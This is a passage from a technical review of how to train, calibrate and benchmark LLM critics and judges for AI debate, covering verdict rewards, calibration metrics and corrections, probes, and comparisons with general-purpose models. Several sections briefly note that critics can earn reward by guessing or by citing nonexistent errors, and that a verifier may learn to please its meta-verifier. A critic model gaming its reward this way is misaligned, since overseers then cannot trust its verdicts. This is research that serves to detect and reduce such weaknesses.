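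Estornell and colleagues checked the reasoning by asking GPT-4o to assess the steps in samples of 500 discussions. Training usually maintained or improved the share of correct steps. However, they sampled only discussions that ended in the right answer, so the test doesn't show how the critics behave when the team gets the answer wrong. They also assessed the actor and the critic together.

The most direct measure of critique quality comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*. They trained a single model to solve problems and to choose between conflicting solutions. The model answers a problem several times, reads two of its own solutions, criticises them and answers again. It earns +1 if the new answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. A language model then scored the criticisms written by a 4-billion-parameter version, which the team compared with a model trained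 only to solve problems:

| Quality | Maximum | Trained to solve problems only | Also trained on self-debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the disagreement | 2 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Criticism is correct | 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Criticism is specific | 2 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Engages and revises appropriately | 2 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Total | 9 | 3.17 | 3.74 |

Correctness accounts for only 0.10 of the 0.57-point improvement, and even after training the criticisms earned less than a third of the available marks for correctness. Specificity improved about twice as much. On the 2024 AIME, training raised the accuracy of a team of five agents after one round of debate from 28.3% to 36.0%, but the correctness of their criticisms of each other hardly changed, from 0.46 to 0.47 out of 3.

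### The best reward for a score

A critic that outputs a score should be rewarded for correct verdicts. Critique-RL provides fairly strong evidence for this, at least in mathematics. Rewards based on revisions barely improved the critic's verdicts, while rewarding the verdicts directly improved them a lot. The Self-Play Critic is also rewarded for correct verdicts, in its case for catching steps that an opponent has altered to introduce errors. None of these experiments trained a critic to judge debates between opposing sides, so applying the result to debates is an extrapolation.

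Rewarding the verdict requires no more labels than rewarding successful revisions, because both are checked against the same answer key. However, a verdict reward alone improves the written criticism less than the two rewards together. In Critique-RL's 3-billion-parameter experiment, the first stage, which rewarded only the verdict, accounted for only 1.7 of the 4.4 points the actor gained over both stages. If another agent or a person will act on the criticism, the developer should then add a reward for successful revisions while keeping the verdict reward.

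Rewarding the critic for a correct verdict also leaves its reasons unchecked, so it can still get the reward by solving the problem on its own or by guessing. Rewarding revisions only partly fixes this, as the hurricane example shows. Where step-level labels exist, it is probably better to reward the critic only if it also identifies the first wrong step. In a ten-step solution, that is much harder to guess than a yes-or-no verdict.

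When a critic's verdicts train another model, accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one. It is safer to handle this by rewarding both kinds of right verdict equally and then requiring high confidence before accepting an answer than by penalising some mistakes more than others. With uneven rewards, the best-rewarded verdict is not always the most likely one. The correction reward in Critique-RL, for example, could make "wrong" the best verdict on an answer that was probably right. Requiring high confidence only works if the confidence scores are trustworthy, and a simple verdict reward does not encourage that, because a right verdict earns 1 whether the critic reports 51% confidence or 99%. Other rewards score the accuracy of the reported confidence as well as the verdict.

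## Turning the critic's output into calibrated probabilities

To get trustworthy confidence scores, a developer can look for a better source than the number the critic writes, correct the scores afterwards, or reward well-calibrated confidence during training. All three methods require a way to measure calibration.

### Three measures

Suppose a critic gives 100 verdicts. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them and gets 45 right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40 and gets 24 right. Its overall accuracy is 69%. The 60% verdicts are perfectly calibrated, but the 90% verdicts are right only 75% of the time.

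Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here that gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is

$$\frac{45(0.1)^2 + 15(0.9)^2 + 24(0.4)^2 + 16(0.6)^2}{100} = 0.222$$

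The 15 confident mistakes account for more than half of that score. Log loss penalizes such mistakes even more heavily. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the critic gave to the actual outcome. The loss for a wrong verdict is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%. The log loss in this example is 0.662.

The Brier score and log loss are proper scoring rules, which means that a critic gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is $p$ and the critic reports $q$, the expected Brier penalty is

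$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The critic's report affects only the last term, which is zero when $q = p$. Log loss is also lowest at that point.

ECE is easy to game, because a critic can score 0 by reporting the same confidence on every verdict, as 69% would here. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, therefore report ECE but do not use it to choose between methods. The proper scoring rules penalise a critic that fails to separate its good verdicts from its doubtful ones:

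| Confidence reported for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (original) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.662 |
| 69% and 69% | 0 | 0.214 | 0.619 |
| 75% and 55% (log-odds divided by 2) | 0.02 | 0.2095 | 0.609 |
| 75% and 60% (the true rates) | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.607 |

The third row shows a common correction, which is to divide the log-odds by 2. This is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 90%, or 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, or 75%, and 60% becomes about 55%. Accuracy stays at 69% because no verdict changes.

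The last row shows the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of these two groups can reach. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.0135 of the original score of 0.222. To get below 0.2085, the critic would have to give better verdicts or sort them better into sure and unsure.

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and it is noisy when each bin holds only a few verdicts.

### Where to find the confidence

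The simplest way to get a probability from the critic is to ask it to state one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state their confidence in their answers to several sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

The models were more overconfident on harder questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they reported 34.2% confidence, but the true chance of being correct was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years they were underconfident, reporting 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. The confidence levels they stated were also coarse, with non-reasoning models giving a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases. One set of questions was close to a critic's job because it asked how likely a supplied answer was to be correct. About half the answers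 were deliberately false, and the models tended to accept too many of them.

Developers can instead use the probability that the model assigned to its verdict when generating it. This worked well for the GPT-4-Turbo judge that Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned, but it is less reliable when a critic reasons in writing first. Once the critic has written "therefore the second debater is right", the next few words are almost certain to repeat that verdict, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues found stated numbers slightly better calibrated than these probabilities. A critic that answers without reasoning has no earlier conclusion to repeat, but its probabilities can depend on the order of the options. Agnihotri and Kapoor ask each question in both orders and average the results.

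A third method samples the verdict several times and uses the share of samples that give the most common verdict as its probability. Drawing ten samples takes ten times as much compute as drawing one. The share measures how consistent the critic is, so if the critic makes the same mistake in all ten samples, the wrong verdict gets a probability of 100%.

### Reading the critic's activations

The fourth method uses a probe, a small model that takes as input a larger model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). *Calibrating LLM Judges* tested probes on judges that compare two responses. The judge, instructed to mention any doubts, reasoned in writing and then gave its verdict. The probe took the judge's activations at the last word fragment, from a layer near the middle of the model, and used their weighted sum to estimate the chance that the verdict was right.

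The researchers trained each probe on 4,000 labelled verdicts to minimize the Brier score. They compared the probes with stated confidence and with votes over ten samples. Their judges included three prompted models and the versions of those models in Meta's J1 family, which were fine-tuned with reinforcement learning to reason before judging.

The table gives the ECE for choosing between a right and a wrong response. "Familiar" questions came from the collection used to train the probes, and "new" questions came from JudgeBench, a separate test.

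| Judge | Familiar: stated | Familiar: ten samples | Familiar: probe | New: stated | New: ten samples | New: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.075 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.213 | 0.261 | 0.069 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.135 |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.074 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.074 |
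| Qwen 32B, prompted | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, fine-tuned | 0.105 | 0.109 | 0.039 | 0.113 | 0.105 | 0.048 |

The probe had the lowest error in every row, on both kinds of question. Taking ten samples often did worse than asking for a number, and it made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident. The researchers also tested two models with a different internal design. Probes did well on Llama Scout, but ten samples gave a slightly lower ECE on GPT-OSS-20B.

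Fine-tuning did not reliably improve calibration. It raised Llama 70B's accuracy on mathematics from 69.4% to 86.9%, but on the new questions all three fine-tuned judges were slightly or considerably worse calibrated than their prompted versions.

The probes were worse at separating wrong verdicts from correct ones. On JudgeBench, the probe for the prompted Llama 8B had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The probe for the prompted Qwen judge reached 0.71, but the judge's stated confidence already reached 0.69. Much of the improvement in ECE must therefore have come from lowering confidence to a realistic level.

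On RewardBench, an easier test, the fine-tuned Llama 8B was right 84.4% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007, against 0.190 for its probe. The probes were probably underconfident because they had learned roughly how often their judges were right on harder questions. The researchers attribute such results to the probes' caution, which they consider desirable in medicine or law. But confidence that is too low is also miscalibrated, and it would send many good verdicts to human reviewers.

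Probes also need access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models, and a developer may have to train a new probe each time the critic changes.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A cheaper remedy is to collect some labelled verdicts and fit a formula that converts the critic's confidence into a better one. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a number $T$:

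$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the original confidence, $\operatorname{logit}$ converts it to log-odds, and $\sigma$ converts the result back to a probability. The correction in the worked example used $T = 2$. Values of $T$ above 1 move confidence towards 50%, while values below 1 move it away. The developer picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss on the labelled verdicts.

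Platt scaling maps a score $s$ to $\sigma(a\operatorname{logit}(s) + b)$, where $a$ rescales the log-odds and $b$ shifts them up or down. Isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing step function. More flexible methods can correct more kinds of error, but they need more labels.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, and neither does Platt scaling if $a$ is positive. These methods can correct a critic's score from 90% to 75%, but this doesn't make the critic better at distinguishing sound arguments from unsound ones.

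Isotonic regression can make the ranking worse. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to bring model judges' ratings of summaries and other texts closer to human ratings. They measured agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match. For a jury of models, agreement fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on how complete summaries were, but rose from 0.67 to 0.69 on whether answers stuck to their sources.

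Some individual judges lost much more. On one set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.62 to 0.54, because the correction turned many of its 5s into 4s, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.57 to 0.41. The correction is a staircase with flat steps, so it can merge distinct ratings. In a few cases it gave every text the same rating, so the texts could no longer be ranked.

### Using a correction in a new domain

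A developer will usually fit the correction in a domain with plentiful labels, such as mathematics, and then use the critic in other domains. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how well this works across eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and trivia. Small models answered 40 questions in each domain. Judges saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and stated the probability that the model's answer was correct.

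For each pair of domains, the researchers fitted a correction on 24 labelled answers from one and tested it on 24 from the other. They also tried fitting it on 16 labelled answers from the domain where they would use it. These are the results for eight small judges, averaged over 448 combinations of judge and domains:

| Correction | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
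| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | One other domain | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers in the same domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 answers in the same domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the right domain did better than many more from elsewhere, and temperature scaling was the safest formula to carry over.

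The improvements were large partly because these judges were so bad to begin with. Their average Brier score was 0.414 before correction, and even the best method only lowered it to about 0.243, barely better than answering 50% every time. For four stronger judges, which started at 0.299, a Platt correction from another domain made scores slightly worse on average. It also worsened Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.232 to about 0.284, whereas a Platt correction fitted on 16 local labels improved it to about 0.180. This is only one model, but the result makes sense because the wrong correction does more damage to probabilities that are already good.

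Afrin and Shihab found only a weak and unreliable link between how much the success rate on the critic's task differs across two domains and whether a correction carries over from one to the other. They also point out that domains with the same success rate can differ in calibration. For example, if a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being right and the other half 75%, those figures could be accurate in one domain and reversed in another, so that the 25% answers are right three times in four. Half of all answers are right in both domains, but the ECE is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. No method can tell the two situations apart without labels from the new domain or some further assumption.

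Better probabilities can lead to worse decisions if the developer doesn't adjust the acceptance threshold. In one test, the correction pushed so many scores below a fixed threshold of 50% that the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the total penalty for mistakes and abstentions rose.

Agnihotri and Kapoor had more success applying a correction to tasks it wasn't fitted on. Their company, FuturixAI, built a "decision model" by adding an output layer to Qwen3.8-27B and training it to assign probabilities to a list of options. They fitted a Platt correction on 1,024 answers to mathematics problems and applied it to general knowledge, graduate-level science, instruction-following and code. The correction lowered the decision model's ECE in all four areas, but the same procedure raised the ordinary Qwen model's ECE in all of them.

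The decision model was still overconfident about code. Its ECE there fell only from 0.162 to 0.142, whereas fitting on 100 labelled code answers reduced it to 0.090. The model was also overconfident on harder mathematics problems. On those that the answering model mostly failed, it gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. A developer who calibrates a critic on ordinary debates should therefore check it again on hard ones.

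### Rewarding honest confidence

The dominant way to train judges, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), is to reward a right verdict whatever the confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Consider a verdict with a 51% chance of being right. Reporting 51% earns 0.26 on average, while reporting 99% earns only 0.03.

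The penalty gives the model no incentive to choose worse answers. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Log loss lacks this guarantee on open-ended questions. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would get an expected reward of −0.31, while obvious nonsense reported with 0% confidence would get 0. This problem doesn't arise when a critic chooses between two verdicts, because if one is certainly wrong, the other is certainly right and would get a reward of 1.

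Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer either questions that combine facts from several paragraphs or mathematics problems. They then measured ECE on the same kind of question and on other datasets:

| Training | Factual questions | Other datasets | Mathematics | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
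| The same, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The penalty reduced accuracy by less than one point on the questions used for training. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on factual questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The model in this experiment was judging its own answers, so the separate classifier is closer to a critic. It was another copy of Qwen, fine-tuned with log loss to read a question and the first model's solution and predict whether the answer was right. On mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained with the Brier penalty (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67), but on other datasets its AUROC fell to 0.55. A critic trained with a proper scoring rule can evidently be well calibrated on familiar problems and close to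 useless on others.

Later work has mostly continued to study models that answer questions. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), for example, compares the Brier reward with another reward on trivia questions. *VERA* (2026) studies judges, but it estimates the probability that each verdict is right and uses that estimate to guide further training. *Calibrating LLM Judges* cites a 2025 project, *Judging with Confidence*, that calibrated judges to the distribution of human preferences rather than to soundness. Nobody seems to have used a scoring rule as the reinforcement-learning reward for a critic of debates.

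Many critics do not need a scoring-rule reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that when the right label is known, a developer can minimise the scoring rule directly and reach the same optimum without the noise of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts does this, since its objective, log loss, is a scoring rule. A scoring-rule reward is most useful for a critic that reasons in its own words before giving a verdict, because there is no example text for it to imitate.

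### Whether calibration justifies fine-tuning

A general-purpose model is a fairer baseline for a trained critic if its probabilities are first corrected with temperature scaling. The correction also works on probabilities the model writes in its answer, so it doesn't require access to the model's weights.

Agnihotri and Kapoor made this comparison on ProcessBench, where each critic had to judge whether individual steps in mathematical solutions were correct. They gave the decision model and the ordinary Qwen model the same labels for calibration:

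| Model | Labelled solutions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen | 0 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.940 |
| Ordinary Qwen | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |
| Decision model | 0 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.972 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |

Before correction, the decision model looks far better calibrated than the ordinary model. Correction with a hundred labelled solutions removes nearly all of that advantage. The decision model still has a lower Brier score because it is better at ranking right steps above wrong ones, an ability that no correction of this kind could give the ordinary model. The result may not hold for critics trained on debates, because the decision model's makers trained it on decisions in general and ran the test themselves.

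Better calibration alone is therefore a weak reason to fine-tune a critic if the developer can label even a few dozen verdicts in the domain where the critic will work. The case for fine-tuning is stronger without such labels, provided the critic's calibration carries over to that domain. The decision model's calibration carried over fairly well, but that of the classifier trained by Damani and colleagues did not. A developer without labels cannot check whether their own critic's calibration has carried over.

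## Comparing a trained critic with a general-purpose model

Comparing a trained critic with its base, the same model before fine-tuning, shows how much the training helped. To find out whether the training was worthwhile, the developer also needs to compare the critic with the best general-purpose model they could use instead. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge that was about five points more accurate than GPT-4-Turbo, but GPT-4-Turbo was its base, so we don't know how the judge would compare with a stronger model.

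A trained critic can be more accurate than its base model but less accurate than a leading general-purpose model. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a small model to mark mathematical proofs right or wrong. The resulting model was 13 points more accurate than its base and 5.5 points less accurate than GPT-5.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both critics should read the same transcripts, and neither should have written them. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested were worst at judging their own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 79% of its own proofs and between 81% and 92% of other models' proofs. So if GPT-5 wrote the speeches and also served as the general-purpose critic, the test would favour the trained critic. The test should also include debaters, questions and at least one subject that were absent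 from the trained critic's training, because otherwise familiarity would give it an advantage.

The critics also need to be given the same information. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to mark proofs from 0 to 7. It measured their agreement with experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements most. With only the problem and the proof, no model's kappa exceeded 0.53. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64. Reference solutions seem to matter less for a plain verdict. In the experiment by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5's accuracy was 89.3% without them and 89.0% with them.

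A critic that chooses between two answers should judge each pair in both orders. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) does this on several tests and counts a pair as correct only if the critic picks the right answer both times. A critic that always picks the first answer would get about half the pairs right if it judged each pair once in random order. Under this rule it would get none right, and random guessing would score 25%.

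Unequal computing budgets can also reverse a result. The small trained proof grader was right 83.8% of the time in a single pass and 88.1% of the time with a majority vote over five passes. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% and 88.1%. Comparing the trained grader's five-pass score with Gemini's single-pass score would show the grader winning by 2.7 points, even though Gemini was slightly ahead with one pass each and tied with five. Models given the same number of passes may still use different amounts of computation, because one may be far larger or write much longer reasoning, so it helps to report how much computation each model used.

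A prompted model can also score worse than a trained critic for trivial reasons. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) tested a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters that was not trained as a judge, and it failed to produce a usable pair of scores on 77% of questions. Fine-tuning removed the failures by teaching the model the output format, but a better prompt or a more capable model might have removed them too.

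The general-purpose model should also be well prompted as a grader, because beating a weak grader would prove little. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), a simple right-or-wrong evaluator picked what it judged the best of 16 proofs for each problem, and its choices averaged 2.48 marks out of 7. ProofGrader, which gives marks from 0 to 7, picked proofs that averaged 4.14. Choosing by human marks would have given an average of 4.62.

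Finally, if the comparison covers confidence, both critics should get the same labelled verdicts for calibration, as in the experiment by Agnihotri and Kapoor.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a critic is right on 77% of 433 questions. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{433}} \approx 0.020$$

and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 4 points either way. The critic's true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 73% to 81%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, about 1,700.

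Suppose the trained critic gets 333 of the 433 questions right and the prompted model gets 315, a lead of 4.2 points. If the critics had answered different questions, the margin of error on that lead would be almost 6 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Giving both critics the same questions usually reduces the margin, because the lead then depends only on the questions that one critic gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 60 of these and the trained critic is right on 39, the margin is about 3.5 points and the lead is probably real. If there are 160 and it is right on 89, the same lead has a margin of 5.7 points. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

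These calculations assume the questions are independent. Ten debates on each of 43 questions come to 430 transcripts, but they contain much less information than debates on 430 separate questions would, because a critic that misunderstands a question is likely to misjudge most of the debates about it.

### The dispute over JudgeLM

Researchers were already arguing in 2023 and 2024 about whether fine-tuned judges could replace GPT-4, though mostly over general chatbot answers and not reasoning.

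Zhu and colleagues collected 105,000 questions and instructions, paired answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score each pair and explain its scores. They fine-tuned Vicuna models of three sizes on 100,000 of these judgments, which cost about $4,000. In some examples they swapped the two answers, along with their scores, so that the judge would learn to ignore the order. In a small trial, this raised the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders from 73% to 79%.

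They then tested the judges on human verdicts collected for PandaLM, an earlier fine-tuned judge:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% |
| JudgeLM, 7 billion parameters | 65.1% |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% |
| JudgeLM, 13 billion | 69.0% |
| JudgeLM, 33 billion | 75.2% |

The two larger judges scored higher than GPT-4, their teacher. This is possible in principle, because a student can average out its teacher's random mistakes over 100,000 examples. But Zhu and colleagues took GPT-4's score from the PandaLM paper rather than running GPT-4 themselves. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) later tested a newer version of GPT-4 on the PandaLM test and reported a score of 75.8%. The largest JudgeLM beat the earlier GPT-4 score by nine points but would have no lead over the newer one.

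Huang and colleagues took four fine-tuned judges, including the smallest JudgeLM, and tried them on each other's tests and on tests that none of them had trained for:

| Test | Fine-tuned judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM on its own kind of question | 82.4% | 84.2% |
| Prometheus on its own kind of question (correlation) | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Conversations with several turns, all four judges | 49–55% | 66.9% |
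| A correct answer against a better-presented wrong one, all four judges | 17–47% | 64–77% |

The fine-tuned judges matched or beat GPT-4 on tasks similar to their training data, but did much worse than GPT-4 on other tasks. In the last row they scored below chance because they kept preferring the more polished answer. This is a serious weakness in a critic of debates, because a skilled debater can defend a wrong answer with a polished speech. Prometheus also had an advantage in the comparison it won. GPT-4 wrote the labels for both its training and its test, so Prometheus had been trained to predict those labels, while the newer GPT-4 had not.

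Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for their own training data. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth the size of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, to output only a verdict. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, barely less than JudgeLM. Its verdicts also matched those of a Vicuna judge trained on the same data (an F1 of 83) much more closely than they matched GPT-4's (65). This suggests that a judge can do well on that test without a large model's understanding. A comparison of debate critics could include a small classifier to check whether the same is true of its own test.

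The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning caused all of these weaknesses. The judges were fine-tuned from 2023 Llama models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues did not report how those models performed on the same tests before fine-tuning. A small model might favor polished answers even without fine-tuning. Each judge was also trained on a narrow range of evaluation formats, whereas some later projects deliberately used many.

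### Prompted models as raters of debate speeches

A critic trained on debates has to judge speeches better than a prompted model already can. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) measured how well prompted models do this, using 631 opening speeches on 76 topics. IBM had collected the speeches while building a debating system. Human experts gave 152 of them, and automated methods produced the rest, some by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

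The researchers gave 23 models the same instructions as the human raters. Most models with at least 7 billion parameters did fairly well, and some agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other. The strongest models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores overall. The gap was largest for machine-written speeches. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored the human experts' speeches at about 4, as people did, but scored speeches written by GPT-2 at about 1.5, almost two points lower than the human raters did.

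A critic can therefore be good at ranking speeches and bad at matching the human scale, or the reverse. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model matched individual raters' scores better than the 70-billion-parameter version, but ranked the speeches less well. A developer who wants to weight votes or set a threshold needs the scale to be right as well. Correcting the scale seems a poor reason to fine-tune, though, because an adjustment fitted to a few dozen human ratings could do it.

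It's also debatable whether the models were too harsh. The human ratings measure how good a speech seems, which is closer to persuasiveness than to soundness, and a GPT-2 speech can be fluent without making sense. The rated speeches are also old. When Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new ones, all five model judges rated them above the human experts' speeches, but no people rated them, so we don't know whether the judges were right. A debate between current models would consist entirely of speeches like these.

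### A small grader of proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues ran the best-documented recent comparison on reasoning itself. Thirteen judges marked 5,062 proofs by six language models as correct or incorrect. All the judges were former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their country's selection for it. Two judges who marked the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,733 of the proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. They tested it on 292 proofs of new problems from similar competitions and on 560 proofs from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition that was almost entirely absent from the training data.

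| Grader | School competitions, one pass | Five votes | Undergraduate, one pass | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% | 83.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% | 83.8% | 85.1% |
| Trained grader, 8 billion | 83.8% | 88.1% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| Its base, 8 billion | 70.7% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 72.4% |

On the school competitions, training closed about 70% of the gap between the base model and GPT-5. Only 36% of those proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would score 64%, and the base model was not far above that. The margins of error are about 4 points either way, so the order of the trained grader, Gemini and o4-mini could easily change on another sample.

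Training raised the grader's single-pass accuracy by only 2.9 points on undergraduate proofs, compared with 13.1 on the school competitions. Dekoninck and colleagues call the smaller gain notable, but the accuracies before and after training each have a margin of error of more than 3 points. In one pass, o4-mini and the trained grader were both 83.8% accurate on the school competitions, but on the undergraduate proofs o4-mini again scored 83.8% and the trained grader 75.0%. A developer who had tested only on school competition problems would have missed this difference.

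People usually argue for a small critic on cost, but the relevant price comparison is with a cheap general-purpose model. Running GPT-5 on the school-competition test cost $118, which would add up quickly for a critic that scores every step of another model's training. Qwen3-235B, a large open model with no training as a grader, scored 81.8% on the same test for under $4. The trained grader beat Qwen3-235B by only two points in a single pass.

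### A verifier with a second check

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger verifier, mainly to help train a model that writes proofs. They gathered 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier lists the problems it finds and then gives a score. At first, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ the expert's, if its output followed the required format.

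Like other rewards for verdicts, this one leaves the reasons unchecked, so a verifier that gives the expert's score while complaining about an error that doesn't exist earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the alleged problems are real and justify the score. Experts had scored a set of the verifier's analyses for it to learn from. The new reward is

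$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's mark for the analysis. Because the terms multiply, a verifier with the right score now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives its analysis 0.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. This is good evidence that a critic can improve its reasons without losing accuracy. But the same meta-verifier supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier scores highly, even if they are no better.

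The project gives only indirect evidence about how trained critics compare with prompted ones, because its evaluation concentrates on the proofs the system writes. The final model, which both writes and checks proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam according to expert graders, and the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks. The checking must have been good to get that result. But without a run in which a prompted model did the checking, we can't tell how much the verifier's training contributed.

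When Shao and colleagues asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the trained verifier easily found flaws. The verifier's training could explain this difference, but so could the difficulty of judging one's own work, which Dekoninck and colleagues also found.

### Training on many kinds of evaluation

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce tried to make their critics, called FARE, less narrow than the earlier judges by training them on 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing two answers, finding wrong steps, checking an answer against a reference, checking an answer without one, and giving a rating. The examples cover mathematics, code, software tool use, safety and ordinary chat.

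The training method is simple. The model judges each example four times. If any of the four verdicts is right, the team keeps one right attempt, with its reasoning, and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. They then repeat the process with the updated model on new examples. The larger critic, FARE-20B, started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B:

| Test | Base | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
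|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the first wrong step (ProcessBench) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Judging the use of tools (When2Call) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Checking hard answers against a reference (VerifyBench-Hard) | 83.6 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| Choosing the right one of two answers (JudgeBench) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| The same, on other reasoning problems (ReasoningJudgeBench) | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |

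FARE-20B beat its base model on every test, so broad training avoided the collapse that Huang and colleagues described. It matched GPT-5 on the tests of wrong steps and tool use, but scored more than 20 points lower when choosing between two answers.

The explanation is probably that choosing between two answers to a hard question often requires knowing the right one, and fine-tuning adds little such knowledge. In contrast, a critic can check for a wrong step in a written solution by reading the solution. Too little practice at comparing answers is an unlikely explanation, since a third of the training examples were pairs.

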